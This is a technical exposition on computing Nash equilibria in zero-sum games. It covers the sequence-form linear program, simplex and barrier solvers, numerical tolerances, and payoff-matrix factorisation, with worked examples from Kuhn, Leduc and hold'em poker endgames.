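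Two other groups studied the single-evaluation rule at about the same time, but neither gave a linear rate. According to Li and Huang, Sullins and Kash proved that with either kind of update the regrets stay bounded, the average strategies converge at a rate of $1/T$, and the latest strategies approach the set of equilibria. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the alternating version converges to a single equilibrium even if the game has several.

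### What nobody has proved

When CFR runs these rules at every information set, its latest strategies converge linearly in experiments on games such as Leduc poker, but no theorem explains why. Zhang and colleagues' $1/T$ proof for CFR covers only some game trees, and the closed-form rates from 2026 apply only to matrix games.

Gradient methods that update the whole sequence-form strategy at once are an exception. In 2021, Chung-Wei Lee and colleagues proved that an optimistic gradient method converges linearly on game trees. But the guarantee requires small steps, which make the method slow. Ren and colleagues point out that larger steps can worsen its results, as they did on Leduc poker.

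The constants in all these linear rates also depend on the game and can be arbitrarily large even with three actions per player. Some dependence is unavoidable, because the general lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ queries for sufficiently large matrices rules out a linear rate that holds for all games regardless of size. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) studied rules that never forget old payoffs, such as Optimistic Hedge. They proved that for any small number δ there is a 2×2 game in which the latest strategies of such a rule still have a large gap after 1/δ rounds. Optimistic Hedge chooses actions according to the sum of all past payoffs, so if one action has built up a lead of 10 points and then loses only 0.001 points per round, the lead takes 10,000 rounds to disappear.

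A restart discards the old regret sums, and clipping discards only the negative ones. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee for the best iteration holds when their rule clips negative regrets but not when it keeps them. IREG-PRM+ never restarts or discounts its positive regret sums, and Li and Huang conclude from the lower bound that its linear rate must depend on the game.

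## Writing the game as a linear program and solving it exactly

In the game with rows (γ, 0, 0), (0, 2γ, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the regret-matching rule IREG-PRM+ needs about 3.4 trillion iterations per digit of precision when γ is one millionth. The simplex method for linear programs can solve the same game exactly in two steps, whatever the size of γ.

### Replacing the opponent with constraints

The problem $\max_x \min_y x^T A y$ multiplies the players' variables together and contains a minimisation inside a maximisation, so it is not yet a linear program (LP). In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, von Stengel (1999) derives an LP from it by eliminating $y$.

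The rules for legal sequence-form strategies are $Ex = e$ and $x \ge 0$ for player 1, and $Fy = f$ and $y \ge 0$ for player 2. The matrices $E$ and $F$ have one row per information set, plus a row that gives the empty sequence a probability of 1. In the row for an information set, the sequence that leads there has the entry −1, and each sequence that continues from there has the entry 1. The derivation has three steps:

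1. Fix $x$. Player 2's best response is then an LP, which minimises $(A^Tx)^T y$ subject to $Fy = f$ and $y \ge 0$.
2. Replace this LP with its dual. Every LP has a dual with one variable per constraint, and when both have legal solutions, their optimal values are equal. Here the dual maximises $f^T v$ subject to $F^T v \le A^T x$.
3. Let $x$ vary again. The constraints are linear in $x$ and $v$ together, and both players' problems are now maximisations, so they merge into one:

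$$\max_{x,\,v}\; f^T v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ex = e,\quad F^T v \le A^T x,\quad x \ge 0$$

The vector $v$ has one entry for each of player 2's information sets and one for the start of the game. Each entry is player 1's lowest expected payoff from that point on, weighted by the probability that chance and player 1 allow play to reach it. The objective $f^Tv$ is the entry for the start of the game, which is the payoff that $x$ guarantees.

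In Kuhn poker, suppose player 2 holds a Queen and faces a bet. Let $b_J$ and $b_K$ be the probabilities that player 1 opens with a bet when holding a Jack and a King. If player 2 folds, player 1 wins one chip with either card. If player 2 calls, player 1 loses two chips with the Jack and wins two with the King. The two constraints at this information set are

$$v \le \tfrac16\,(b_J + b_K), \qquad v \le \tfrac16\,(2b_K - 2b_J)$$

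The two limits are equal when $b_K = 3b_J$, which is the ratio of value bets to bluffs in Kuhn's solution.

The next table shows player 1's payoffs at all six of player 2's information sets, for the equilibrium strategy in which player 1 always opens with a bet when holding a King.

| Player 2's card | Player 1's opening | If player 2 checks or folds | If player 2 bets or calls | Entry of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
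| Jack | check | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Queen | check | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| King | check | −5/18 | −7/18 | −7/18 |
| Jack | bet | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Queen | bet | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| King | bet | 1/18 | −1/9 | −1/9 |

The last column adds up to −1/18, the value of the game. The table is a short proof that this strategy never loses more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

The dual of the whole program is player 2's version of the same problem. Any feasible $x$ and $v$ give a lower bound on the value of the game, and any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound. The Nash gap of a pair of strategies is the difference between the best bounds those strategies give. LP solvers return a dual solution along with the primal one, so a single run yields both players' strategies.

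### How large the program is

For Kuhn poker, the program has 20 variables (13 sequences for player 1 and seven entries of $v$) and 20 constraints. Its constraint matrix has 68 nonzeros, of which 30 are payoffs and 19 each come from $E$ and $F$. An LP over complete plans would need a table of 1,728 payoffs. The difference grows quickly with the size of the deck:

| Cards in the deck | Complete plans, players 1 and 2 | Sequences per player | Payoff nonzeros |
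|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 and 64 | 13 | 30 |
| 13 | 1.6 million and 67 million | 53 | 780 |

In general, the size of the program is proportional to the size of the game tree. Romanovskii published this result in 1962, but according to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a related method in 1992 that used sequences for one player and complete plans for the other. Their LP could have exponentially many inequalities, so the method generated them only as needed. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel then used sequences for both players, which gives the program above.

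### Solving the 3×3 game exactly

In a matrix game, $E$ and $F$ are single rows of ones. For the game with rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1), the row player's program is to maximise $v$ subject to

$$3x_1 \ge v, \quad 3x_2 \ge v, \quad -3x_1 - 4x_2 + x_3 \ge v, \quad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1, \quad x \ge 0$$

Suppose the column player uses all three columns at equilibrium. Each column must then give the row player the same expected payoff, because the column player would drop any column that gave more. The three inequalities become equations, which give $x_1 = x_2 = v/3$ and $x_3 = 10v/3$. These probabilities add up to $4v$, which must equal 1, so $v = 1/4$ and $x = (1/12, 1/12, 5/6)$.

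If the row player also uses all three rows, they must all earn the same amount $u$:

$$3y_1 - 3y_3 = u, \quad 3y_2 - 4y_3 = u, \quad y_3 = u$$

The solution is $y_3 = u$, $y_1 = 4u/3$ and $y_2 = 5u/3$, so $u = 1/4$ and $y = (1/3, 5/12, 1/4)$. No probability is negative and the two values agree, which proves that these strategies are an equilibrium.

A wrong guess about which actions the players use fails this check. If both players used only their first and third actions, the equations would give the row strategy (1/7, 0, 6/7) and a value of 3/7. But the column player could then concede 0 instead of 3/7 by switching to the second column.

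Von Stengel states the general rule, called complementary slackness, that every action a player uses at equilibrium must be a best response. In a game tree, the rule applies to sequences of actions. Once the solver has identified the sequences in use, it can find the strategies by solving linear equations. CFR never solves these equations, and its average strategy only gradually approaches their solution.

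### The simplex method

A game has far too many possible combinations of actions to try them all. Even the 3×3 game has 49, since each player has seven nonempty sets of actions. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s, moves from one combination to a better one. Each iteration has five steps:

1. **Find the corner.** The current basis is a set of variables, one for each constraint. The solver sets all other variables to zero and solves the linear equations for the basis. The result is a corner of the feasible region.
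2. **Find the matching prices.** A second system of equations gives the dual variables, which in a game describe a candidate strategy for the opponent.
3. **Look for an improvement.** The solver checks whether raising any of the variables at zero would improve the objective. If none would, the corner is optimal.
4. **Move along an edge.** Otherwise it raises one such variable until a variable in the basis reaches zero.
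5. **Swap the two variables** and update the equations.

The table lists the corners when the column player starts by always playing the third column.

| Corner | Column strategy | What the rows earn | Matching row strategy | What the columns concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | −3, −4, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | (4/7, 0, 3/7) | 3/7, −12/7, 3/7 | (1/7, 0, 6/7) | 3/7, 0, 3/7 |
| 3 | (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

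At the first corner, the first column concedes 0 and the third concedes 1, so the solver raises the probability of the first. It stops at 4/7, where the first row earns as much as the third, because raising the probability further would increase the column player's loss. At the second corner, the second column concedes less than the others, so the solver raises its probability until the second row earns as much as the other two. At the third corner, no column is better than any other, so the run ends.

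The strategy at a corner depends only on the basis, not on the path that led there, so earlier mistakes do not affect it.

Most of the time in each iteration goes to solving the two systems of equations and searching for an improving variable. The solver keeps a factorised copy of the basis, which it can update quickly after a swap. A common rule of thumb is that the number of iterations is a few times the number of constraints. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs on which the method visits exponentially many corners.

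Game trees also cause the solver to perform many iterations that make no progress. If player 1 never checks a King in Kuhn poker, the sequences "King, check, call" and "King, check, fold" both have probability zero. The equation for that decision still needs a variable in the basis, so one of the two is in the basis with value zero. A step that would push it below zero has length zero, so the solver swaps variables without changing the strategy. The final basis may contain "King, check, fold", the kind of mistake that refined equilibria rule out.

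A simplex run stopped early gives a valid strategy for only one player. Primal simplex keeps one player's strategy valid throughout, while the other player's candidate can have negative probabilities until the end. Dual simplex does the reverse. To track the Nash gap during a run, Zhang and Sandholm ran both versions side by side and compared their objective values.

### The barrier method

The barrier method, also called the interior-point method, approaches the solution through the inside of the feasible region. It replaces complementary slackness with a softer condition. For the 3×3 game, let $u$ be a number slightly above every row's payoff, and $v$ a number slightly below every column's. The condition is

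$$x_i \,(u - \text{payoff of row } i) = \mu, \qquad y_j \,(\text{payoff of column } j - v) = \mu$$

for a small positive number μ. At an exact equilibrium, all six products are zero. Adding the six equations gives $u - v = 6\mu$, so the Nash gap is at most 6μ. In a game tree, the bound is μ times the total number of sequences of both players. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Choose a smaller μ.
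2. Replace the conditions with their linear approximation at the current point, as in Newton's method, and solve for the changes to all variables at once.
3. Move in that direction, stopping short of any point where a probability or a margin would reach zero.
4. Stop if $u - v$ is below the target. Otherwise repeat.

Near the solution of the 3×3 game, the points that satisfy the conditions lie almost on a straight line:

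$$x \approx (\tfrac1{12},\; \tfrac1{12} - 0.2\mu,\; \tfrac56 + 0.2\mu), \qquad y \approx (\tfrac13 - 1.2\mu,\; \tfrac5{12} - 0.6\mu,\; \tfrac14 + 1.8\mu)$$

With μ = 0.001, the value of the game lies between 0.247 and 0.253, and no probability is off by more than 0.002.

The method needs few iterations because the path is straight. The linear approximation ignores only the product of the change in a probability and the change in its margin. If μ falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the second row's probability changes by about 0.00018 and its margin by about 0.011, so the product is about 2% of the new μ. In the next tenfold reduction, the error is about 0.2%, so a single step can shrink the gap tenfold. Even if μ fell only by a factor of three per iteration, a gap of 1 would shrink to 10⁻⁸ in 17 iterations. The proven bound on the number of iterations grows with the square root of the program's size,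 but in practice the number is usually between ten and a hundred.

If there are several solutions, the barrier method ends in the middle of the set. In Kuhn poker, simplex returns a strategy for player 1 that always or never bets a King, since those are the two corners of the set of optimal strategies. The barrier method returns a mixture of the two. A further stage called crossover can move the barrier method's result to a corner. Users need a corner solution if they want a basis, for example to compute a refined equilibrium.

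### Why the barrier method can run out of memory

To find the changes in step 2, the solver usually forms the matrix $MDM^T$, where $M$ is the program's constraint matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that changes in every iteration. It then factorises $MDM^T$ into a triangular matrix times its transpose. Simplex also factorises a matrix, but one made of columns of $M$, which are often sparse.

An entry of $MDM^T$ is nonzero whenever two constraints share a variable. In a hold'em endgame where all five shared cards are visible, each of player 1's hands can face 990 opposing hands. If both players can hold any hand, a single variable such as "this hand, bet" appears in at least 990 constraints. Every pair of those constraints gives a nonzero entry, so 990 nonzeros in $M$ produce about 490,000 in $MDM^T$. Factorising the matrix can add still more.

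One endgame from Zhang and Sandholm's tests has 95,220 sequences, or roughly 47,600 per player. If the triangular matrix had one row for each of player 2's sequences and filled in completely, it would occupy about nine gigabytes. Computing it would take about 3.6 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per iteration, or an hour on a processor core that performs ten billion a second.

They ran the commercial solver Gurobi on one core, with a one-hour limit, on nine endgames in which the betting was on the last card. The payoff matrices had between 23 million and 61 million nonzero entries. Without compressing these matrices, the barrier method ran out of time or memory on all nine endgames. Simplex solved seven, taking between 81 seconds and 48 minutes and using 2.1 to 5.7 gigabytes of memory on each. That is 80 to 95 bytes of memory per nonzero entry, although storing an entry and its position takes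 only about 12.

On games with sparser payoff matrices, the barrier method is often much faster. The next table gives running times on one core, with a 30-minute limit.

| Game | Sequences | Payoff nonzeros | Simplex | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 4×3 board | 639,984 | 82,076 | 81 s | 1.5 s |
| Battleship, 3×2 board | 1,658,904 | 3,345,408 | over 30 min | 20 s |
| Goofspiel, 5 ranks | 5,332,052 | 1,574,400 | over 30 min | 267 s |
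| Sheriff (a smuggling game) | 1,005,006 | 2,003,501 | 2.8 s | 208 s |

In Sheriff, the smuggler's optimal strategy uses very few sequences, so few variables have to move away from zero. This may explain why simplex solves the game so quickly. For a new game, it is therefore worth trying both methods and solving from each player's side.

Some LP solvers avoid factorisation. Zhang and Sandholm adapted one that needs memory proportional to the number of nonzeros and converges almost linearly. Gurobi consistently outperformed their solver, which did not reach the target gap within two hours on either of two hold'em endgames, even after compression.

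### What "exact" means

An LP solver normally uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and accepts small violations of the constraints. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance as 10⁻⁶. In Kuhn poker, seven constraints add up to the game's value, so the reported value could be too high by up to 7 × 10⁻⁶. By the same calculation, the error could reach 0.05 in a game with 50,000 information sets. Actual errors are usually far smaller, because the solver finds a corner of the feasible region by solving equations. When Ganzfried solved a three-player version of Kuhn poker, no player could gain more than 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ by deviating.

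The tolerance can make a solver accept a wrong solution when the payoffs are badly scaled. In the game with the parameter γ, the value is 2γ/(3 + 2γ), or about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ when γ is one millionth. Suppose a solver returns the strategy of always choosing the third row, with a value of 10⁻⁶. This strategy guarantees the row player only 0, because the first two columns pay 0 against it. But the solution violates the constraints by only 10⁻⁶, which is within the tolerance, and its reported value is higher than the true one. If the user first multiplies all payoffs by one million, the game's value becomes 0.67 and the same strategy clearly fails the test.

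This problem is inherent in game trees because the payoff matrix contains the probabilities of the chance moves. With five shared cards visible and all hands equally likely, each pair of private hands has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. All the numbers in the constraints for rare hands can then be near or below the tolerance, so the solver may accept almost any strategy for those hands. Rescaling individual rows and columns helps, and solvers do some of this automatically.

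A user can check the result without trusting the solver's tolerances:

1. Set any negative probabilities to zero.
2. Go through each player's information sets from the start of the game, and rescale the probabilities at each one so that they add up to the probability of the sequence that leads there.
3. Compute both best responses in separate code and subtract to get the Nash gap.

Zhang and Sandholm used the first two steps to repair the output of the factorisation-free solver. They proved that the resulting exploitability is at most $\varepsilon n^4$ times the largest payoff entry, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance of the output from an optimal solution and $n$ is the number of sequences. The bound is loose, but it shows that exploitability after the repair still goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

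On the seven endgames that simplex solved without compression, the gaps were between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ big blinds, at least 10,000 times smaller than the gap of Cepheus, the limit hold'em strategy, though the games are much smaller too. With compression, the barrier method's gaps on the eight last-card endgames ranged from 9 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 3,000 with the same settings. Some of the published convergence curves also drop below zero. For simplex, this happens because of how Gurobi reports its objective values.

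An exact answer requires rational arithmetic, which stores every number as a fraction of two integers. Solving the whole program this way is slow, so a common approach is to find the final basis with an ordinary floating-point solver, then solve only that basis's equations in fractions. If no probability is negative and increasing any variable from zero would not improve the objective, the solution is proven to be exact. The payoffs in the program must also be exact. In Kuhn poker, they are weighted by the 1/6 probability of each deal, which has no exact binary form, but multiplying all the weighted payoffs by six makes them integers.

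The fractions can become very long. For 1,000 equations with integer coefficients up to 10, the general upper bound is about 2,500 digits for each numerator and denominator, though sparse equations usually give much shorter numbers. For most purposes, a small gap confirmed by a separate best-response calculation is enough, and "exact" in papers on game solving usually means this.

### Rhode Island hold'em and the limits of linear programming

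In 1997, Koller and Avi Pfeffer solved poker games with up to 140,000 nodes by linear programming. The largest success came in 2005, when Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved Rhode Island hold'em, whose game tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Each player receives one private card, two shared cards follow, and there are three rounds of betting.

The direct LP would have had about 91 million rows and as many columns. Gilpin and Sandholm first merged situations that are strategically identical, such as hands that differ only by a swap of suits. This step is lossless, so an equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. Merging reduced the program to 1.24 million rows and columns with 50.4 million nonzeros, and removing dominated actions made it slightly smaller. The barrier method of the commercial solver CPLEX then took seven days and 17 hours and used 25 gigabytes of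 memory. That is about 500 bytes per nonzero, roughly 40 times the space needed to store the entries themselves.

Texas hold'em was too large to solve exactly by LP, since even the two-player limit game has about 10¹⁸ nodes and merging identical situations does not shrink it nearly enough. Early programs solved simplified versions by LP, but had to split the game into two phases to fit it into memory, which introduced strategic errors. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2007), in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, report that the fastest LP solvers needed several orders of magnitude more memory than the game itself. They switched to the excessive gap technique and solved a simplified version of all four betting rounds in one run. The resulting program beat seven earlier ones, including some whose strategies came from LPs. In the same year, Zinkevich and colleagues used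 CFR to solve simplified games with up to 10¹² states.

After that, most researchers stopped using linear programming for large games. Brown and Sandholm (2016), in *Strategy-Based Warm Starting for Regret Minimization in Games*, put its limit at games of 10⁷ to 10⁸ nodes. In 2022, Farina and Sandholm still called standard simplex and interior-point solvers unviable for large games.

The payoffs take up nearly all of the memory, and an iterative method does not have to store them. In the endgame with 95,220 sequences, the payoff matrix has 58.7 million nonzeros, while $E$ and $F$ together have fewer than 200,000.

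## Shrinking the payoff matrix so that the linear program fits in memory

Payoff matrices can be very large outside poker too. *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) uses a test game in which each player has 11 actions, but chance decides which are available in a given round. A strategy has to cover every possible set of available actions, so the LP has 13,313 variables and 126,904,320 nonzeros. Gurobi took about 293 seconds to solve it, and a twelfth action would more than quadruple the number of nonzeros.

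Many of these entries are copies or multiples of the same few payoffs. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives the loss of this structure as one reason exact LP solutions remain impractical for large games.

### Replacing a block of payoffs with two vectors

Zhang and Sandholm restore some of that structure by writing the payoff matrix as

$$A = \hat A + UV^T$$

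where $\hat A$, $U$ and $V$ together have far fewer nonzeros than $A$. The LP uses $A$ only through the product $A^Tx$, which now equals $\hat A^T x + V(U^T x)$. A new vector of variables $w$ stands for $U^T x$, and the program becomes

$$\max_{x,\,v,\,w}\; f^T v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ex = e,\quad U^T x = w,\quad F^T v \le \hat A^T x + Vw,\quad x \ge 0$$

Since $x$ determines $w$, the new program has the same solutions as the old one.

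In the game with random menus, suppose that the payoff depends only on the two chosen actions and that chance draws the players' menus independently. Player 2 then needs to know only how often player 1 plays each of the 11 actions across all menus. If $w$ holds those 11 totals, $U$ and $V$ together have about 135,000 nonzeros, compared with 127 million in $A$.

Poker needs more than one such total, because the stronger hand wins at a showdown. With the hands sorted by strength, the signs of the payoffs form two triangles. Zhang and Sandholm's simplest example is an n×n matrix with a single triangle of nonzeros. An 8×8 matrix with ones on and above the diagonal and zeros below it has 36 nonzeros. Its top right quarter is a 4×4 block of ones, which equals a column of four ones times a row of four ones. Removing that block leaves two 4×4 triangles, which split in the same way.

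| Part of the matrix | Entries in $A$ | Entries to store |
|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–4, columns 5–8 | 16 | 8 |
| Rows 1–2, columns 3–4, and rows 5–6, columns 7–8 | 8 | 8 |
| Four 2×2 triangles, left in $\hat A$ | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 28 |

Each split halves the size of the blocks and doubles their number, so every level needs about $n$ stored entries, and there are $\log_2 n$ levels. The exact total here is $n\log_2 n + n/2$, plus one entry in the equations for each new variable. The saving is small for eight hands, but for 1,024 hands the total is 10,752 entries instead of 524,800, about 49 times fewer.

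The singular value decomposition, the standard way to factor a matrix, would take more memory than the triangular matrix itself. It saves memory when a few pairs of vectors approximate a matrix well, but the triangular matrix has full rank, so an exact decomposition of the 8×8 example takes eight pairs of dense vectors, or 128 numbers. Zhang and Sandholm's factors also have high rank in poker, but they save memory because they are sparse.

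### Finding the blocks automatically

Finding the single product $uv^T$ that removes the most nonzeros is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Zhang and Sandholm therefore use a greedy method:

1. Pick a row at random and use it as $v$.
2. For every row of the matrix, divide its nonzero entries by the matching entries of $v$ and find the most common ratio. Use that ratio as the row's entry in $u$ if subtracting the product would remove more nonzeros than it creates. Otherwise use zero.
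3. Do the same for the columns, with $u$ fixed, and alternate until nothing improves.
4. If $u$ and $v$ both have more than one nonzero, store them and subtract $uv^T$ from the matrix. Then start again.
5. Stop when failed attempts outnumber successful ones.

On the 8×8 triangle, suppose the method starts from the third row, which has ones in columns 3 to 8. Only rows 1 to 5 have more ones than zeros in those columns, so the product covers rows 1–5 and columns 3–8. Subtracting it removes 27 of the 36 nonzeros and creates three new nonzeros, leaving 12. With the 11 nonzeros of $u$ and $v$, the total is 23, fewer than the 28 from repeated halving.

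In the worst case, a bad early choice can leave the method with a factorisation larger than the best one by a factor proportional to the size of the matrix. The starting vector $u$ also matters, because if its entries were random, hardly any two ratios would agree and the method would find nothing.

A second version of the algorithm never stores $A$. It generates one row or column at a time from the rules of the game and subtracts the products found so far. On the eight river (last-card) endgames from the previous section, this took between 68 and 181 seconds on one core and at most 58 megabytes of memory.

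| Game | Payoff nonzeros | After factorisation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 4×3 board | 82,076 | no change | none |
| Goofspiel, 5 ranks | 1,574,400 | no change | none |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 30,924 | 13,712 | 2.3 times |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 95,056 | 31,522 | 3.0 times |
| River endgame 7 | 23,087,696 | 445,810 | 52 times |
| River endgame 1 | 58,707,847 | 740,218 | 79 times |

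The reduction was by a factor of 52 to 80 across the eight river endgames and one that starts a betting round earlier. The matrices for two river endgames with more bet sizes shrank by a factor of about 110 when the algorithm could modify the stored matrix directly. The Battleship and Goofspiel matrices were already sparse. The Battleship game in the table has about one nonzero for every eight sequences, so its payoffs do not account for most of the memory used.

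Compression reduced the solver's memory use by less than it reduced the matrix. On the seven endgames that simplex could also solve uncompressed, simplex needed 159 to 269 megabytes with compression, 13 to 22 times less than without it. The barrier method, which had failed on every uncompressed endgame, ran in at most 1.7 gigabytes with compression.

### Separating the cards from the betting

The greedy method treats a poker matrix as an arbitrary table of numbers, but much of the matrix's structure follows from the rules of the game. The legal bets don't depend on the private cards, so every pair of hands has the same betting tree. If a player folds, the cards don't affect the payoff. At a showdown, the cards determine only who wins, and the betting determines the amount won.

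Farina and Sandholm turned this into a formula with the Kronecker product $C \otimes P$, the matrix obtained by replacing each entry $c$ of $C$ with the block $cP$:

$$A = C \otimes P + W \otimes S$$

The matrices $C$ and $W$ have one row for each of player 1's hands and one column for each of player 2's. $C$ holds the probability of each pair of hands. $W$ holds that probability if player 1's hand wins, its negative if the hand loses, and zero if the hands tie. $P$ and $S$ depend only on the betting tree. $P$ lists the payoffs when a player folds, and $S$ lists the amounts at stake in each showdown.

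Kuhn poker has this form. With the cards in the order Jack, Queen, King, its card matrices are

$$C = \frac16\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \frac16\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Two of the five betting sequences end in a fold, so $P$ has two nonzeros, −1 and 1. The other three end in a showdown, so $S$ has three nonzeros, 1, 2 and 2. With six pairs of cards and five endings for each, $A$ has 30 nonzeros.

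The fold part compresses easily. Every entry of $C$ is 1/6 except on the diagonal, where both players would hold the same card. The program can therefore sum player 1's betting frequencies across all cards and subtract the frequency for the card that player 2 holds. In hold'em, the corrections for all pairs of hands that share a card go into the sparse remainder $\hat A$.

For the showdown part, Farina and Sandholm propose two techniques. Technique A runs the greedy algorithm on the win–lose matrix $W$ alone, which has only one row per hand, and then combines the result with $S$. Technique B uses the ranking of the hands. If player 2 calls a bet while holding card $j$, player 1 wins with every higher card and loses with every lower one. Let $t_j$ be the total probability with which player 1 bets, added up over card $j$ and all higher cards. Player 1's expected showdown payoff is then proportional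 to

$$t_{j+1} - (t_1 - t_j)$$

which takes three entries however large the deck is. The running totals satisfy $t_j = t_{j+1} + x_j$, where $x_j$ is the probability of betting with card $j$, so each total needs only one short equation. In matrix terms, technique B inserts the inverse of a sparse triangular matrix $M$ between $U$ and $V^T$, and the equation for $w$ becomes $U^Tx = M^Tw$.

In Kuhn poker with $n$ cards, the payoff matrix has $5n(n-1)$ nonzeros, and technique B replaces them with $24n - 10$. This increases the count from 30 to 62 for three cards, but reduces it from almost five million to 23,990 for 1,000 cards.

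Farina and Sandholm tested both techniques on the eight river endgames, this time with the larger menu of bet sizes that Libratus used. The table gives the number of nonzeros and the time needed to compute the factorisation.

| Endgame | Uncompressed | Greedy method | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 7 | 51 million | 1.74 million, 13 min | 407,000, 0.42 s | 274,000, 0.32 s |
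| River 2 | 177 million | 11 million, 2 h 21 min | 1.02 million, 0.75 s | 672,000, 0.57 s |
| River 5 | 479 million | out of memory | 2.52 million, 1.02 s | 1.65 million, 0.73 s |

Technique A shrank the matrices by a factor of 125 to 197, and technique B by a factor of 186 to 290. The greedy method shrank them by a factor of 16 to 31 on the five endgames it could handle. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the greedy method, because Farina and Sandholm stopped it after 1,000 iterations and did not use the version that avoids storing $A$. But even that version took 68 seconds on River 7 with the smaller menu, more than 100 times as long as either new technique took with the larger menu.

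The new factorisations also caused fewer numerical problems. With the greedy method's output, Gurobi stopped with numerical errors on River 8 and River 2, and on River 6 it finished but took longer than with no compression. With either new technique, Gurobi found an exact corner solution in all eight endgames, while the uncompressed program for River 8 ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes.

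Samid Hoda and colleagues had already used the same structure to save memory in their iterative smoothing method, and *Smoothing techniques for computing Nash equilibria of sequential games* (2008) reports approximate equilibria for games four orders of magnitude larger than conventional methods could handle. A factorised matrix also speeds up the calculation of $Ay$ on a graphics processor. Technique A is faster than technique B there, because technique B has to solve a triangular system at every step.

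The formula extends to endgames that start earlier. The next shared card is public, so each possible card has its own block of the matrix, and the program can factorise the blocks one at a time. Outside poker, however, Farina and Sandholm know of no practically relevant game with this structure. In Battleship, for example, a shot's result depends on both the target and the hidden ship, so the payoffs don't split into one part for the private information and one for the moves.

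### Solving only part of the tree

Another way to shrink the program is to leave out positions that cannot affect the answer. Suppose player 1 can stop, for a payoff of 0, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can either end the game, giving player 1 a payoff of −1, or enter a huge subgame worth between −10 and 10 to player 1. Player 1 should stop whatever the subgame is worth, because player 2 can hold player 1 to at most −1 by ending the game. The value of the game is therefore exactly 0, and the program can leave out the subgame.

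Zhang and Sandholm, in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, call such a partial tree, together with its strategies, a certificate. Unexplored positions have only a lower and an upper bound on their payoffs. A program can check the certificate's Nash gap in time proportional to its own size, and the guarantee holds however the players behave in the parts left out. The algorithm for finding one works as follows:

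1. Start with only the root of the tree.
2. Solve the partial game twice by LP, once with every unexplored position at its lower bound and once at its upper bound. The difference between the two values bounds the Nash gap.
3. Take each player's strategy from the game with the bounds that favour that player. Expand every unexplored position that these two optimistic strategies reach together with positive probability.
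4. If there are none, stop. The strategies from the two games with unfavourable bounds form an exact equilibrium.

An LP solver suits this method because a corner solution gives many sequences a probability of exactly zero. CFR typically returns strategies that give every sequence some probability, so the third step would expand far too much. Simplex can also start each round from the previous solution, since only a few constraints change.

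The results below are all for exact equilibria. In this version of Leduc poker, players may raise as often as they like, so the game tree is infinite. The table counts only positions with up to 12 consecutive raises.

| Game | Positions | Expanded | Share | Needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 ranks, second player sees each bid | 2,006,323 | 21,948 | 1.1% | 4,438 |
| Search game | 234,705 | 13,682 | 5.8% | 5,526 |
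| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 337,312 | 9.4% | 105,769 |
| Goofspiel, 6 ranks | 2,006,323 | 266,756 | 13.3% | 171,343 |
| Goofspiel, 5 ranks, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 1,854,858 | 21.7% | 1,388,172 |

The algorithm solved an infinite version of Leduc exactly, because it never expanded a position with more than 12 consecutive raises. In each family of games, it expanded a smaller share of the positions as the game grew. It saved much less than factorisation did in hold'em, but it also made savings in Goofspiel, where factorisation made none.

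How small a certificate can be depends on the game. If players alternate moves with no hidden information or chance, a certificate needs only about the square root of the number of positions. Matrix games have small approximate certificates because some nearly optimal strategies mix only a few actions. But the bound on the number of actions grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so each further digit of precision multiplies it by 100. An exact certificate can require the whole matrix, as in the 3×3 game, where the only equilibrium uses every row and column.

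Zhang and Sandholm also constructed a game tree with no small certificate, even an approximate one. The players play $T$ rounds of matching pennies, each worth $1/T$ points. After each round, player 2 learns what player 1 chose, but player 1 does not learn player 2's choice. If the tree has $N$ terminal positions, any certificate with gap $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $N^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ positions, which is nearly all of them when $\varepsilon$ is small. Both players must randomise in every round, so almost every line of play remains possible.

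Even when a small certificate exists, finding it may be hard. Approximating the smallest certificate to within better than a logarithmic factor is NP-hard. A program that can only explore the game step by step can take time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate, because the useful branch may be the last one it tries.

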